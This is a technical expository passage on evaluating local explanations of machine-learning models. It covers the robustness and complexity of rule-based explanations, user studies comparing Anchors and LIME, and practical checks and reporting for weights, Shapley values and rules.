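Requiring a rule to hold for every possible input rarely works for text models that represent words as points in a continuous space. If the other words can move anywhere in that space, the only sufficient reason is often the whole text. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets each word outside the explanation move only within the smallest box that contains its k nearest neighbours. An *optimal robust explanation* is the set of words with the lowest total penalty that guarantees the same prediction under all such changes. If every word has the same penalty, it is the shortest such set.

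La Malfa and colleagues prove that such an explanation has precision 1 under any distribution confined to the allowed changes. Unlike an anchor's precision, this guarantee depends only on which changes are allowed, not on how often D produces each one.

An anchor with high precision is usually not robust in this sense. The researchers generated anchors for film reviews (SST) and tweets, using a language model to replace words, and passed them to a neural network verifier.

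| Model and texts | Average precision of anchors | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

La Malfa and colleagues had expected more of the anchors to be robust, because the boxes were small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors sampled. But sampling measures how often the prediction changes, while a verifier checks whether it changes anywhere in the box. Many points in the box don't correspond to any word, so a counterexample may not correspond to any actual text. The 0% therefore doesn't mean that each anchor would fail under some replacement with real words.

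The method can also extend an anchor by the fewest words needed to make it robust, and it can detect bias. For example, if every robust explanation includes the director's name, then changing the name within its box can change the prediction.

The largest networks in these tests had about 20,000 parameters, and the longest texts had 100 words. Running times were hard to predict. One of the two algorithms took 48 seconds on a two-word review and 0.4 seconds on a nine-word one, and the other sometimes failed to finish within two hours.

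### Why short rules are hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) show that these difficulties aren't limited to any one algorithm. For models with yes-or-no features, they ask whether some rule with at most k conditions has precision of at least τ when fair coin flips set the other features. Under that distribution, as with Anchors' default text sampling, the shortest rule that reaches this precision also has the highest coverage.

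For 0.5 ≤ τ < 1, the question is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from the number of possible rules, and the PP part from calculating the precision of each one. At τ = 1, a single counterexample shows that a rule fails, so no counting is needed.

Sampling can replace the counting if we accept a margin γ. We then only need to distinguish rules with precision of at least τ from those with precision of at most τ − γ, and we ignore the cases in between. Anchors makes much the same concession with its tolerance.

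Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, even with the margin, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a rule within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest length, for any α above 0, unless P = NP. With 100 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 63, so even a guarantee that weak would be nearly useless. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with d and doesn't set a limit at any particular d, but it explains why a better beam search won't provide a general guarantee on coverage.

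The result concerns the worst case over all models and inputs, so weaker guarantees are still possible. In *Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) give an efficient algorithm that needs only queries to the model. It is guaranteed to find short, precise rules for most randomly drawn inputs, but not all. The bound on rule length depends on how short the model's rules can be in general, not on the shortest rule for the given input. That may be enough for a developer who reviews many predictions, but a particular loan applicant has no assurance of getting a short, precise rule.

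Restricting the model to a decision tree also helps, because a rule's precision is then a sum over the leaves and is easy to compute. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that, for decision trees, finding a short rule with a given precision is in NP, and conjectures that it is still NP-hard.

Even for trees, questions about the whole set of explanations can be hard. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) gives an efficient way to find every feature that appears in at least one sufficient reason, but proves that deciding whether some sufficient reason contains a given group of features is NP-complete. Counting the sufficient reasons that contain one feature is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. An auditor can therefore check efficiently whether age appears in any of a tree's sufficient reasons for a decision, but has no known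 efficient way to count the ones that include it.

### A region for a linear explanation

The guarantees so far apply to rules. A linear explanation doesn't come with a region where it holds, and *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar et al., 2024) adds one. The method takes a finished explanation and searches for the largest box around x within which the explanation's fidelity stays above a chosen threshold.

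Suppose a credit score rises by one point per $1,000 of income up to $90,000 and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns $79,000, the linear explanation gives a slope of one point per $1,000. If we accept errors of up to 2 points, the explanation holds up to $92,000, so the largest interval centred on the applicant in which it is guaranteed to approximate the score runs from $66,000 to $92,000. If the lender approves scores above 65, the anchor "income above $65,000" guarantees approval with no upper limit on income, but it gives no estimate of the score.

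A box also limits how far every feature can move, while an anchor fixes a few features and lets the rest vary over the whole of D. An explanation with a wide box may therefore still fail for an applicant who differs greatly in one feature.

If we can only query the model, the certificate for a box is statistical. If 59 uniform draws from a box chosen in advance all meet the threshold, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the box does. The draws could still miss a narrow strip where the explanation fails. Searching many boxes also requires a correction like the one for checking many rules.

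### Exact reasoning about a surrogate tree

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) keeps exact reasoning but applies it to a decision tree. The tree may be the model itself or a surrogate fitted to a black box, either over all inputs or near one instance. REASONX turns each root-to-leaf path into linear constraints, and users can add their own. A lender could, for example, exclude the case of an applicant with a mortgage but no home.

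In one example, a decision tree predicts that a cup of water is liquid if the room temperature plus the heat added by a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. Given only that the room is at −10 °C, ReasonX can deduce that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Anchors needs a complete instance, and its rules put conditions on separate features, so it can't express this sum. State and colleagues' comparison lists only factual rules for Anchors. ReasonX also gives contrastive rules and examples, which describe what would have to change to get a different prediction, and it can analyse several models at once.

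These answers are exact for the tree. If the tree is a surrogate, they apply to the original model only as far as the two agree. State and colleagues define a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's prediction. This is the precision of the leaf's rule on the data used to build the tree.

Suppose 50 training points reach a leaf and the black box agrees with the tree on 48 of them. The estimated fidelity is 0.96, but the KL bound at β = 3 allows a true value as low as about 0.85. That bound is still too optimistic, because the tree chose its splits to fit those same points. A user who wants to apply the rule to the black box has to test it on fresh samples, as with an anchor.

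## What people can predict from weights and from rules

A test on fresh samples shows how often a rule holds, but not whether people can use it. To measure that, researchers show people explanations of a few predictions and ask what the model will output for other inputs. They record how many cases people answer and what fraction of those answers are right. They need both measures because a cautious person can be right more often by answering fewer cases.

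### Simulated readers

Ribeiro and colleagues first used programs in place of people. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a neural network on each of three datasets, which covered income, reoffending and loans. Each simulated reader used the explanation of one instance to predict the model's outputs on a separate test set.

The simulated reader of an anchor answers only when the rule's conditions hold. LIME's weights include no such conditions, so the researchers had to decide when a reader would apply them. Their naive reader applies the weights to every test case, however different it is from the explained instance. Their selective reader answers only when the surrogate's probability exceeds a threshold, which they tuned until LIME's precision equalled that of Anchors.

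| Data and model | Precision, Anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, selective LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
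| Reoffending, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors have much higher precision than LIME, but their precision is measured only on the 1% to 29% of cases where they apply, while LIME's is measured on all cases. For the boosted trees on the income data, a reader who used the anchor where it applied and tossed a coin elsewhere would be right about 54% of the time, whereas the naive LIME reader was right 81% of the time.

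At equal precision, LIME had higher coverage in five of the nine comparisons and Anchors in the other four, including all three on loans. The lender example shows how LIME can have higher coverage. The surrogate with equal weights scores an applicant with only a stable income at 0.5 and every other applicant at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7 for either answer, the reader skips that applicant and predicts the other seven cases correctly. The equally precise anchor "income and guarantor" covers only two of the eight cases and never predicts a refusal.

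Real readers couldn't use the selective strategy as it was set up, because the researchers tuned its thresholds on the test data. These thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often varied widely between models on the same dataset. The simulated reader also does the arithmetic exactly, which few people would.

In the earlier aLIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues instead assumed that a LIME explanation applied to every instance within some distance of the explained one, and they varied that distance. aLIME's rules were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage on both datasets, income and hospital readmission. In the later paper, they found that a distance threshold always did worse for LIME than a probability threshold. For boosted trees on the income data, LIME went from behind the rules to twice their coverage between the two papers. The rule search had also changed, so the new condition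 may not account for the whole reversal. But the comparison depends on an assumption about how people read weights, and the aLIME paper acknowledges that only experiments with people can show what LIME's real curve looks like.

### The study with 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student started with one of two datasets, income or reoffending, and looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten random test cases. They repeated this with the other dataset and the other kind of explanation. They also predicted a visual question-answering model's answers to 20 questions about each of two images, before and after seeing explanations. The researchers told them to answer only if very confident, and otherwise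 to choose "I don't know".

The last two columns multiply precision by the share answered, which gives approximately the share of all cases that students got right.

| Task and explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, Anchors | Right, LIME | Right, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 61% | 43% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 71% | 54% |
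| Reoffending, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 54% | 24% |
| Reoffending, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 46% | 43% |
| First image | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 41% | 30% |
| Second image | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 41% | 27% |

Students were much more precise with anchors than with LIME in four of the six comparisons. Precision was nearly equal after one explanation on the reoffending data, and slightly higher with LIME after two explanations on the income data. Students were also faster with anchors. After one explanation on the income data, they took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5 with LIME.

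Much of the gain in precision came from students answering fewer cases. Before seeing any explanation, they answered 63.5% of the reoffending cases with a precision of 83.1%, so they got about 53% of all cases right. After seeing one anchor, they got 24% of all cases right.

Which method is better therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Suppose a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. After one explanation on the income data, LIME gives the higher total only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.6 points. On the reoffending data, LIME gives the higher total unless a wrong answer loses more than about 59 points, because students with LIME were just as precise and answered more than twice as many cases. An auditor who can refer doubtful cases to someone else may prefer anchors, but a rule that rarely applies is of little use to someone who has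 to predict every decision.

The sample is small. If half the students saw each kind of explanation on each dataset, each tabular result comes from about 13 people and 130 predictions. The 100% for anchors on the income data is then based on about 56 answers. Establishing a precision above 95% would take 59 correct answers in a row, even if the answers were independent, and they weren't, because each student gave several. A second explanation raised LIME's precision by 22 points on one dataset and lowered it by 25 on the other, so the particular explanations and test cases probably mattered a lot.

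Letting students abstain suits Anchors, because a rule makes it clear when to answer. Ribeiro and colleagues built the method to provide this legitimate advantage, but they also chose precision among confident answers as the main measure of success. They had also designed LIME, so they had no obvious reason to present it badly, but they were arguing for the newer method.

Showing several anchors can also produce conflicts, where two rules with opposite predictions apply to the same input. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reproduced the tabular setup of Ribeiro and colleagues, who had considered such conflicts unlikely, and found them for every dataset and model. A reader who meets a conflict cannot tell from the rules which prediction to follow.

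### When people must answer every case

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required participants to answer every case. They tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods on neural networks trained on the income data and on film reviews. The 32 undergraduates completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses in total.

In the test on new inputs, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 other inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the test on altered inputs, participants saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted the model's output for a changed version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

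Hase and Bansal also made sure the model was wrong on half the inputs, so that participants couldn't do well just by guessing the true label. In the study with 26 students, the test cases were random, and someone who knew the subject could have done well that way.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

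| | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Income data | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Film reviews | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| New inputs | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Altered inputs | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

LIME's gain on the income data was the only statistically significant result for either method (p = 0.014). It doesn't establish that LIME is better than Anchors, because the gap of about 6 points between them on that data is roughly one standard error. The gain also wouldn't remain significant under a strict correction for the ten comparisons Hase and Bansal made between a method and its baseline across the two datasets, which would require a p-value below 0.005.

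One of their film reviews shows why a rule can fail to help when the input changes. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. The rule no longer applied, and the prediction became negative. LIME didn't help either, because it gave all five of its words weights below 0.04.

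Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measured. If we replace every "I don't know" in the students' tabular results with a coin flip, each method leads in two of the four comparisons, and average accuracy is about 72% with LIME and 69% with Anchors. Neither study gives strong evidence that one method makes people more accurate over all cases. There is better evidence that anchors help people avoid confident mistakes, but it comes from only one small study.

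The studies also differed in how many explanations they showed participants. Ribeiro and colleagues showed one or two, while Hase and Bansal showed 16 and took them away before participants made predictions on new inputs. Some participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants who rated an explanation higher then predicted more accurately. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

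### Explanations that give away the answer

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a program to predict a model's output from an input and its explanation. With 16 training examples, its accuracy was 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. With 1,000 examples, these rose to 100%, 93.7% and 88.7%. The methods rank in the same order as in Hase and Bansal's results on the income data, which Chen and colleagues take as support for their approach.

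But the program received the explanation of the same case it had to predict. Hase and Bansal used different inputs for explanation and testing because LIME's explanation of an input includes an estimate of the model's output for that input, which would make the prediction trivial. The program's perfect score is therefore weak evidence about whether LIME helps people predict the model's output on a new input.

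Chen and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by asking crowd workers whether raising a particular feature would increase the model's output. The workers saw an instance, the model's output and an explanation. With 20 people in each group, average accuracy was 69.4% with LIME, 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% with no explanation. The poor result for SHAP fits the earlier sickness-score example, in which the signs of the Shapley values were misleading. Accuracy with LIME varied widely between workers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to some of them never learning how to use the weights.

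### Later comparisons

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found that researchers had studied rules less than feature weights or examples. In the largest recent comparison of rules and weights, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants tried to predict a neural network's classifications of wines or mushrooms from six features. One group saw the weights of a linear surrogate, another saw a small decision tree, and a third saw both on different trials. All participants had to answer every case.

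These surrogates described the whole model, so participants didn't have to judge where an explanation applied. The researchers also chose cases so that each surrogate agreed with the model 90% of the time, so the study compares the two formats at equal fidelity.

The better format depended on the data and on whether participants could still see the explanation. On the mushroom data, which is less linear, accuracy with the explanation in view was 78.7% for the tree and 65.6% for the weights. When participants had to rely on memory, accuracy with the tree fell to 63.9% on both datasets, while accuracy with the weights didn't change significantly. On the wine data, participants relying on memory did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). If anchors are also hard to remember, Hase and Bansal's test on new inputs put them at a disadvantage.

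Participants also had to flip the model's prediction by changing one feature. On the wine data they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with a tree, but on the mushroom data the formats didn't differ significantly.

In a preliminary study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. Some multiplied weights by values but rounded heavily and ignored small terms, and one said that totals close to zero were hard to judge. Others skipped the arithmetic and judged by the sign of each weight and how high the feature's value looked. Unlike the simulated LIME readers, neither group calculated every score exactly.

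Other recent studies measure different things, and their rankings don't carry over to prediction on new inputs. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 438 people understood six kinds of display for a loan model. LIME's display had the highest average comprehension score, 41.2, and Anchors' had the lowest, 23.0. But the questions were about the case on the screen, and some were about which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision each way, information that an anchor doesn't contain. All the displays also used the same feature order and contribution values, by default those from SHAP, so the study compared ways of presenting an explanation, not the methods that produce it.

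In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with an AI system's advice. Their decisions were no more accurate with explanations based on feature weights than with the other forms of assistance, which included rules. A good decision in that task sometimes means rejecting the model's advice, so someone could predict the model perfectly and still decide badly.

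## Choosing an objective and checking the result

User studies haven't shown that either weights or rules are better in general, so the choice should start from what the reader wants to know. The two objectives produce different explanations for the lender's approved applicant.

| Question | Objective | Answer for the applicant | Settings to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the output shift with each feature? | Local linear fit (LIME) | Income 0.75, guarantor 0.25, collateral 0.25 | D and the bandwidth |
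| How does a change in output divide among the features? | Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | Income 2/3, guarantor 1/6, collateral 1/6 | The baseline |
| Which conditions keep the prediction fixed? | Rule (Anchors) | Income and guarantor | D and τ |

A developer who wants to know which inputs the model responds to can start with a linear fit. An analyst who has to account for the whole difference between a flagged payment and a normal one needs Shapley values, because LIME's weights may not add up to that difference. A caseworker who will apply the explanation to other cases needs a rule, because only a rule includes the conditions under which it applies.

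A refused applicant who asks what to change needs a counterfactual, an altered input that gets a different prediction. None of the three directly provides one. An anchor for a refusal, for example, lists conditions that keep the refusal in place.

The first choice is provisional. If the rule turns out very long or the linear fit very poor, it's worth trying another objective.

### A prediction close to the cut-off

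Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor with nine conditions for a prediction of 0.57 about a married high-school graduate in a blue-collar job. The anchor included age, race and country, and left only the type of employer, capital gains and working hours unconstrained. They concede that such a rule offers little insight beyond showing that the prediction is close to the decision boundary.

A linear explanation can at least rank the nine features. Suppose it gives education a weight of 0.10 and country a weight of 0.01. The prediction is only 0.07 above the cut-off of 0.5, so the surrogate predicts that changing education would reverse it but changing country would not. The rule lists both as conditions without ranking them. Querying the model once for each change would show whether the surrogate is right about this person.

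### Why no explanation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat explanation methods as ways of approximating a function. The explanation is the surrogate g, from a permitted family G, that solves

minimise E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to x, and the loss ℓ measures the gap between f and g on the altered copy. The expected loss must be zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered copy. They show that eight methods fit this form with a linear g and differ only in how they alter the input and in their loss.

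| Method | How it alters the input | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla gradients | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the input by a factor approaching 1 | Gradients |
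| LIME | Keeps or removes features, weighted by its kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Keeps or removes features, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Removes one feature at a time | Changes in output |

Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns the error that even the best surrogate must make somewhere:

d(f, G) = the minimum over g in G of the maximum over x of ℓ(f, g, x)

By the theorem, if an explanation's loss never exceeds ε in one neighbourhood, however small ε is, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(f, G). The proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from x to the input where the explanation's loss is largest.

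For the lender, the linear function with the smallest maximum error is

−1/3 + 2/3 · income + 1/3 · guarantor + 1/3 · collateral

Its largest error is 1/3, so d(f, G) is 1/9 with a squared loss. Every linear explanation of this lender is therefore wrong by at least 1/3 in some case. With a cut-off of 0.5, this function also gets all eight decisions right. Neither of the earlier LIME fits did, so the choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of neighbourhood.

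The theorem establishes that an explanation can be called best only for a specified neighbourhood, but it is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may contain inputs that nobody will ever submit, and the theorem bounds the largest error there, not the average. One method could therefore still outperform another in every neighbourhood that matters in practice.

Han and colleagues explained 100 life-expectancy predictions from a neural network, changed the features that each method ranked as least important, and measured how far the output moved. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. A method can therefore score well because its perturbations resemble the benchmark's.

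Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for choosing among methods, called model recovery. If the model belongs to the surrogate's family, the explanation should reproduce it. Suppose a score rises by one point per $1,000 of income, and the applicant earns $79,000. Adding noise to the income recovers the slope of 1, while replacing the income with zero gives a weight of 79. They therefore recommend additive noise for continuous inputs, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary ones. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for general discrete inputs. But 79 is the right answer for a reader who asks how much the income adds to the score compared with no income, so the question still has to be chosen before the method.

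Their analysis doesn't cover Anchors, which fixes the surrogate as the constant f(x) and searches for a region where that constant is accurate enough.

### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

Günther and colleagues define informativeness relative to a set F of models that the reader considers possible. They compare two smaller sets:

- F_predict contains the models in F that give the same output as f for x.
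- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the given explanation is also valid.

An explanation is *non-trivial* if F_explain is strictly smaller than F_predict, so that it rules out at least one model. It is *informative* for a sample size n if R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict), where R_n is the Rademacher complexity, the capacity to fit random labels:

R_n(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · g(xᵢ) ]

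The xᵢ are n random inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supremum (sup) is in effect the largest value that any model in the set can reach.

For anchors, the explanation is a rule and its exact precision p. The models output a score between −1 and 1, whose sign gives the class. Günther and colleagues prove three results for input distributions that have a density. The second and third also require the density to be positive.

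1. If p is below 1 and F contains decision trees of every depth, the anchor is not informative for any n.
2. If F contains only trees up to a fixed depth, every anchor is informative once n is large enough.
3. If p = 1 and the rule has positive coverage, the anchor is informative for every n, even when F contains trees of every depth.

The first result holds because a deep tree can isolate each test point in a tiny leaf. Suppose a rule has precision 0.98 and 1,000 test points satisfy it. For any labels we assign to those points, some tree matches them all with leaves small enough to keep the rule's precision at 0.98. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to do this. If p = 1, the tree can't change the class on any part of the region that has positive probability.

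Other explanations follow a similar pattern.

| Explanation | Not informative if we know only that f is | Informative if we also know that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable, with bounded outputs | The gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate |
| Shapley values | A decision tree | The tree's depth is limited |
| One counterfactual | A decision tree | The tree's depth is limited |

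A user who can only query the model can't rely on the third result, because sampling can't establish that p = 1. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose facts about the model, such as its simplicity, or supply explanations that hold across a region. For example, a gradient explanation could come with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius.

These results depend on the inputs being continuous. For the lender's eight cases, 128 possible yes-or-no models approve the applicant. If the cases are equally likely, learning that the rule "income" has precision exactly 0.75 leaves 48 of those models, because the model must refuse exactly one of the other three cases with an income. Learning instead that "income and guarantor" has precision 1 leaves 64 of the 128. The less precise rule eliminates more models here because it covers more cases.

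The gradient results don't transfer directly to LIME either. Günther and colleagues expect many of them to hold for gradients averaged over small neighbourhoods, but LIME's default neighbourhood is wide.

### Testing whether a straight line is suitable

In *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2022) argue that linear surrogates are not always both unambiguous and faithful. Their method, Adapted Post-hoc Explanations (APE), uses the model's decision boundary to assess whether a linear explanation suits the instance.

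In the fraud example, the payment with the card abroad and the phone at home scored 0.9. Changing either location alone lowers the score to 0.1. If the effects were additive, changing both would lower it to −0.7, but the model returns 0.9. These four queries show that no linear function of the two locations can fit the model's scores exactly.

For numerical inputs, Seldon's *LinearityMeasure* describes how to measure a model's non-linearity by comparing the output for a weighted average of several inputs with the same weighted average of their outputs. The earlier credit score, for example, stops rising at an income of $90,000. Incomes of $79,000 and $101,000 score 79 and 90, which average 84.5, but their average income of $90,000 scores 90. The 5.5-point gap shows the bend before a surrogate is fitted. A gap of zero for a few inputs doesn't prove that the model is linear, since it may bend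 elsewhere.

### Checking weights

The first check is R² on fresh samples. Fit the surrogate to one set of copies, draw a second set from the same D, weight it with the same kernel and calculate

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average output on the second set. Han and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations don't hold any copies back for this purpose, so a surrogate can overfit a small sample.

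Suppose a model's output has no linear relation to any of a text's 50 words. A plain least-squares fit to 100 copies will still have an R² of about 0.5 on those copies, but about −1 on fresh copies, which is worse than always predicting the average. If the fit used 5,000 copies, its R² on them would be only about 0.01. A large drop in R² on fresh copies therefore means that the fit used too few copies.

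If R² is low on both sets, a linear fit approximates the model poorly in this neighbourhood, and more copies won't help. The exception is a model whose output barely changes. If every output lies between 0.97 and 0.99, R² may be close to zero even though the best linear fit has a typical error of at most 0.01. The typical error should therefore be reported alongside R².

The next check is to repeat the whole procedure about ten times with different random seeds. Knab and colleagues note that explanations can vary because of changes in the input, the sampling or the model, and that readers can't tell which is responsible, so only the seed should change between runs. The check fails if features swap places in the ranking or weights change sign, and the remedies are larger or better-chosen samples. Two features that keep swapping places may be tied, like the lender's guarantor and collateral,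 in which case the explanation should present them as tied.

Finally, refit the surrogate at half and double the bandwidth. This needs no new queries if enough of the stored copies still have substantial weight. Their effective number is

(Σ π(z))² / Σ π(z)²

At ν ≈ 0.60, 5,000 copies generated by fair coin flips are equivalent to about 2,000 equally weighted copies when there are three features, but to only about 11 when there are 20. With 20 features, new copies need to be drawn closer to the instance.

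For the lender, income has the largest weight at every bandwidth, so the claim that it matters most passes this check. The size of the guarantor's weight changes with the bandwidth, so the two have to be reported together. A change of sign is the worst failure, because the explanation then can't support a general claim that the feature raises or lowers the output near this input.

Shapley values have no bandwidth to vary, so the equivalent check is to recompute them with a second reasonable baseline. Confirming that the values add up to the change in output isn't a useful test of KernelSHAP, because the method forces them to.

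### Checking a rule

For a rule, the first check is precision on fresh samples. Suppose Anchors returned the earlier loan rule, an income of at least $65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, at τ = 0.95. We fix the number of draws in advance, generate that many new copies that satisfy the rule, and count how often the model's prediction changes.

Suppose the prediction changes in 6 of 300 draws. The estimated precision is 294/300 = 0.98. The 95% lower bound is the precision at which 6 or fewer changes would have a 5% chance. This is about 0.96, so the rule passes. The KL bound from the search is slightly lower, about 0.954, because it is an approximation that is never higher than the exact bound.

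With 300 draws, a rule passes at τ = 0.95 if it has at most eight disagreements. A good rule can still fail, since one with a true precision of 0.97 would produce nine disagreements on average and fail more than half the time. The remedy is a larger sample, planned in advance, rather than repeated batches of 300 until one passes. But a rule with 30 disagreements almost certainly has a precision below 0.95, so the search needs to run again with stricter settings.

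The same method can find unnecessary conditions by dropping one condition at a time and measuring the precision of the shorter rule. If its precision still meets the threshold, the dropped condition wasn't needed, and the shorter rule covers at least as many inputs.

The next step is to measure precision on real inputs that the search did not use. Using separate inputs is especially important for tabular Anchors, which builds its copies from validation rows. Suppose the lender holds back 1,000 past applications and the rule applies to 100 of them. If the model approves 98, the estimate is again 0.98, but the lower bound is only about 0.94 because there are fewer cases. The lender would need more applications to certify 0.95 for real applicants.

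A rule can also pass on fresh copies and clearly fail on real data, or the reverse. As with the mortgage rule, such a gap means D doesn't represent the people the model will assess, so a forecast about them should use the figure from real data.

The last check is coverage, measured on the same real inputs. Here it is 100/1,000, or 10%. A rule that applies to almost nobody except the person it explains, like the nine-condition rule, may be correct but of little use for other cases. When several rules are available, it also helps to check whether any two apply to the same input and give opposite predictions. If they do, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising τ.

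### What to report

Sarpong and Commey organise the assumptions that should accompany an additive attribution under five headings:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, which the prediction is compared with
- the path from the reference to the input
- the perturbation distribution
- the conservation rule, which fixes the quantity that a method passes back through a network

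LIME depends mainly on the perturbation distribution, and KernelSHAP depends mainly on the value function and the reference. The path and the conservation rule matter for methods that use a model's gradients or internal layers. The taxonomy doesn't cover precision-constrained rules, which need their own entries.

| | LIME weights | Shapley values | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, and the output explained | Version, and the output explained | Version, and the prediction explained |
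| Assumptions | Features, D, kernel and bandwidth | Features, baseline, and how missing features are filled in | Features, D and τ |
| Computation | Number of queries and limit on features | Number of queries and sampling method | Beam width, ε, δ and any cap on queries |
| Checks | Fresh R², typical error, variation between runs and bandwidths | Variation between runs and baselines | Precision on fresh and real data, with bounds, and coverage |

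For the loan rule, the caseworker's summary could be short: "The model usually approves applicants who earn at least $65,000 and spend at most 30% of their income on debt. It approved 294 of 300 simulated applicants who met both conditions, and 98 of 100 real ones. The rule applied to 10% of past applications and can't be used to predict the model's decisions on the rest."
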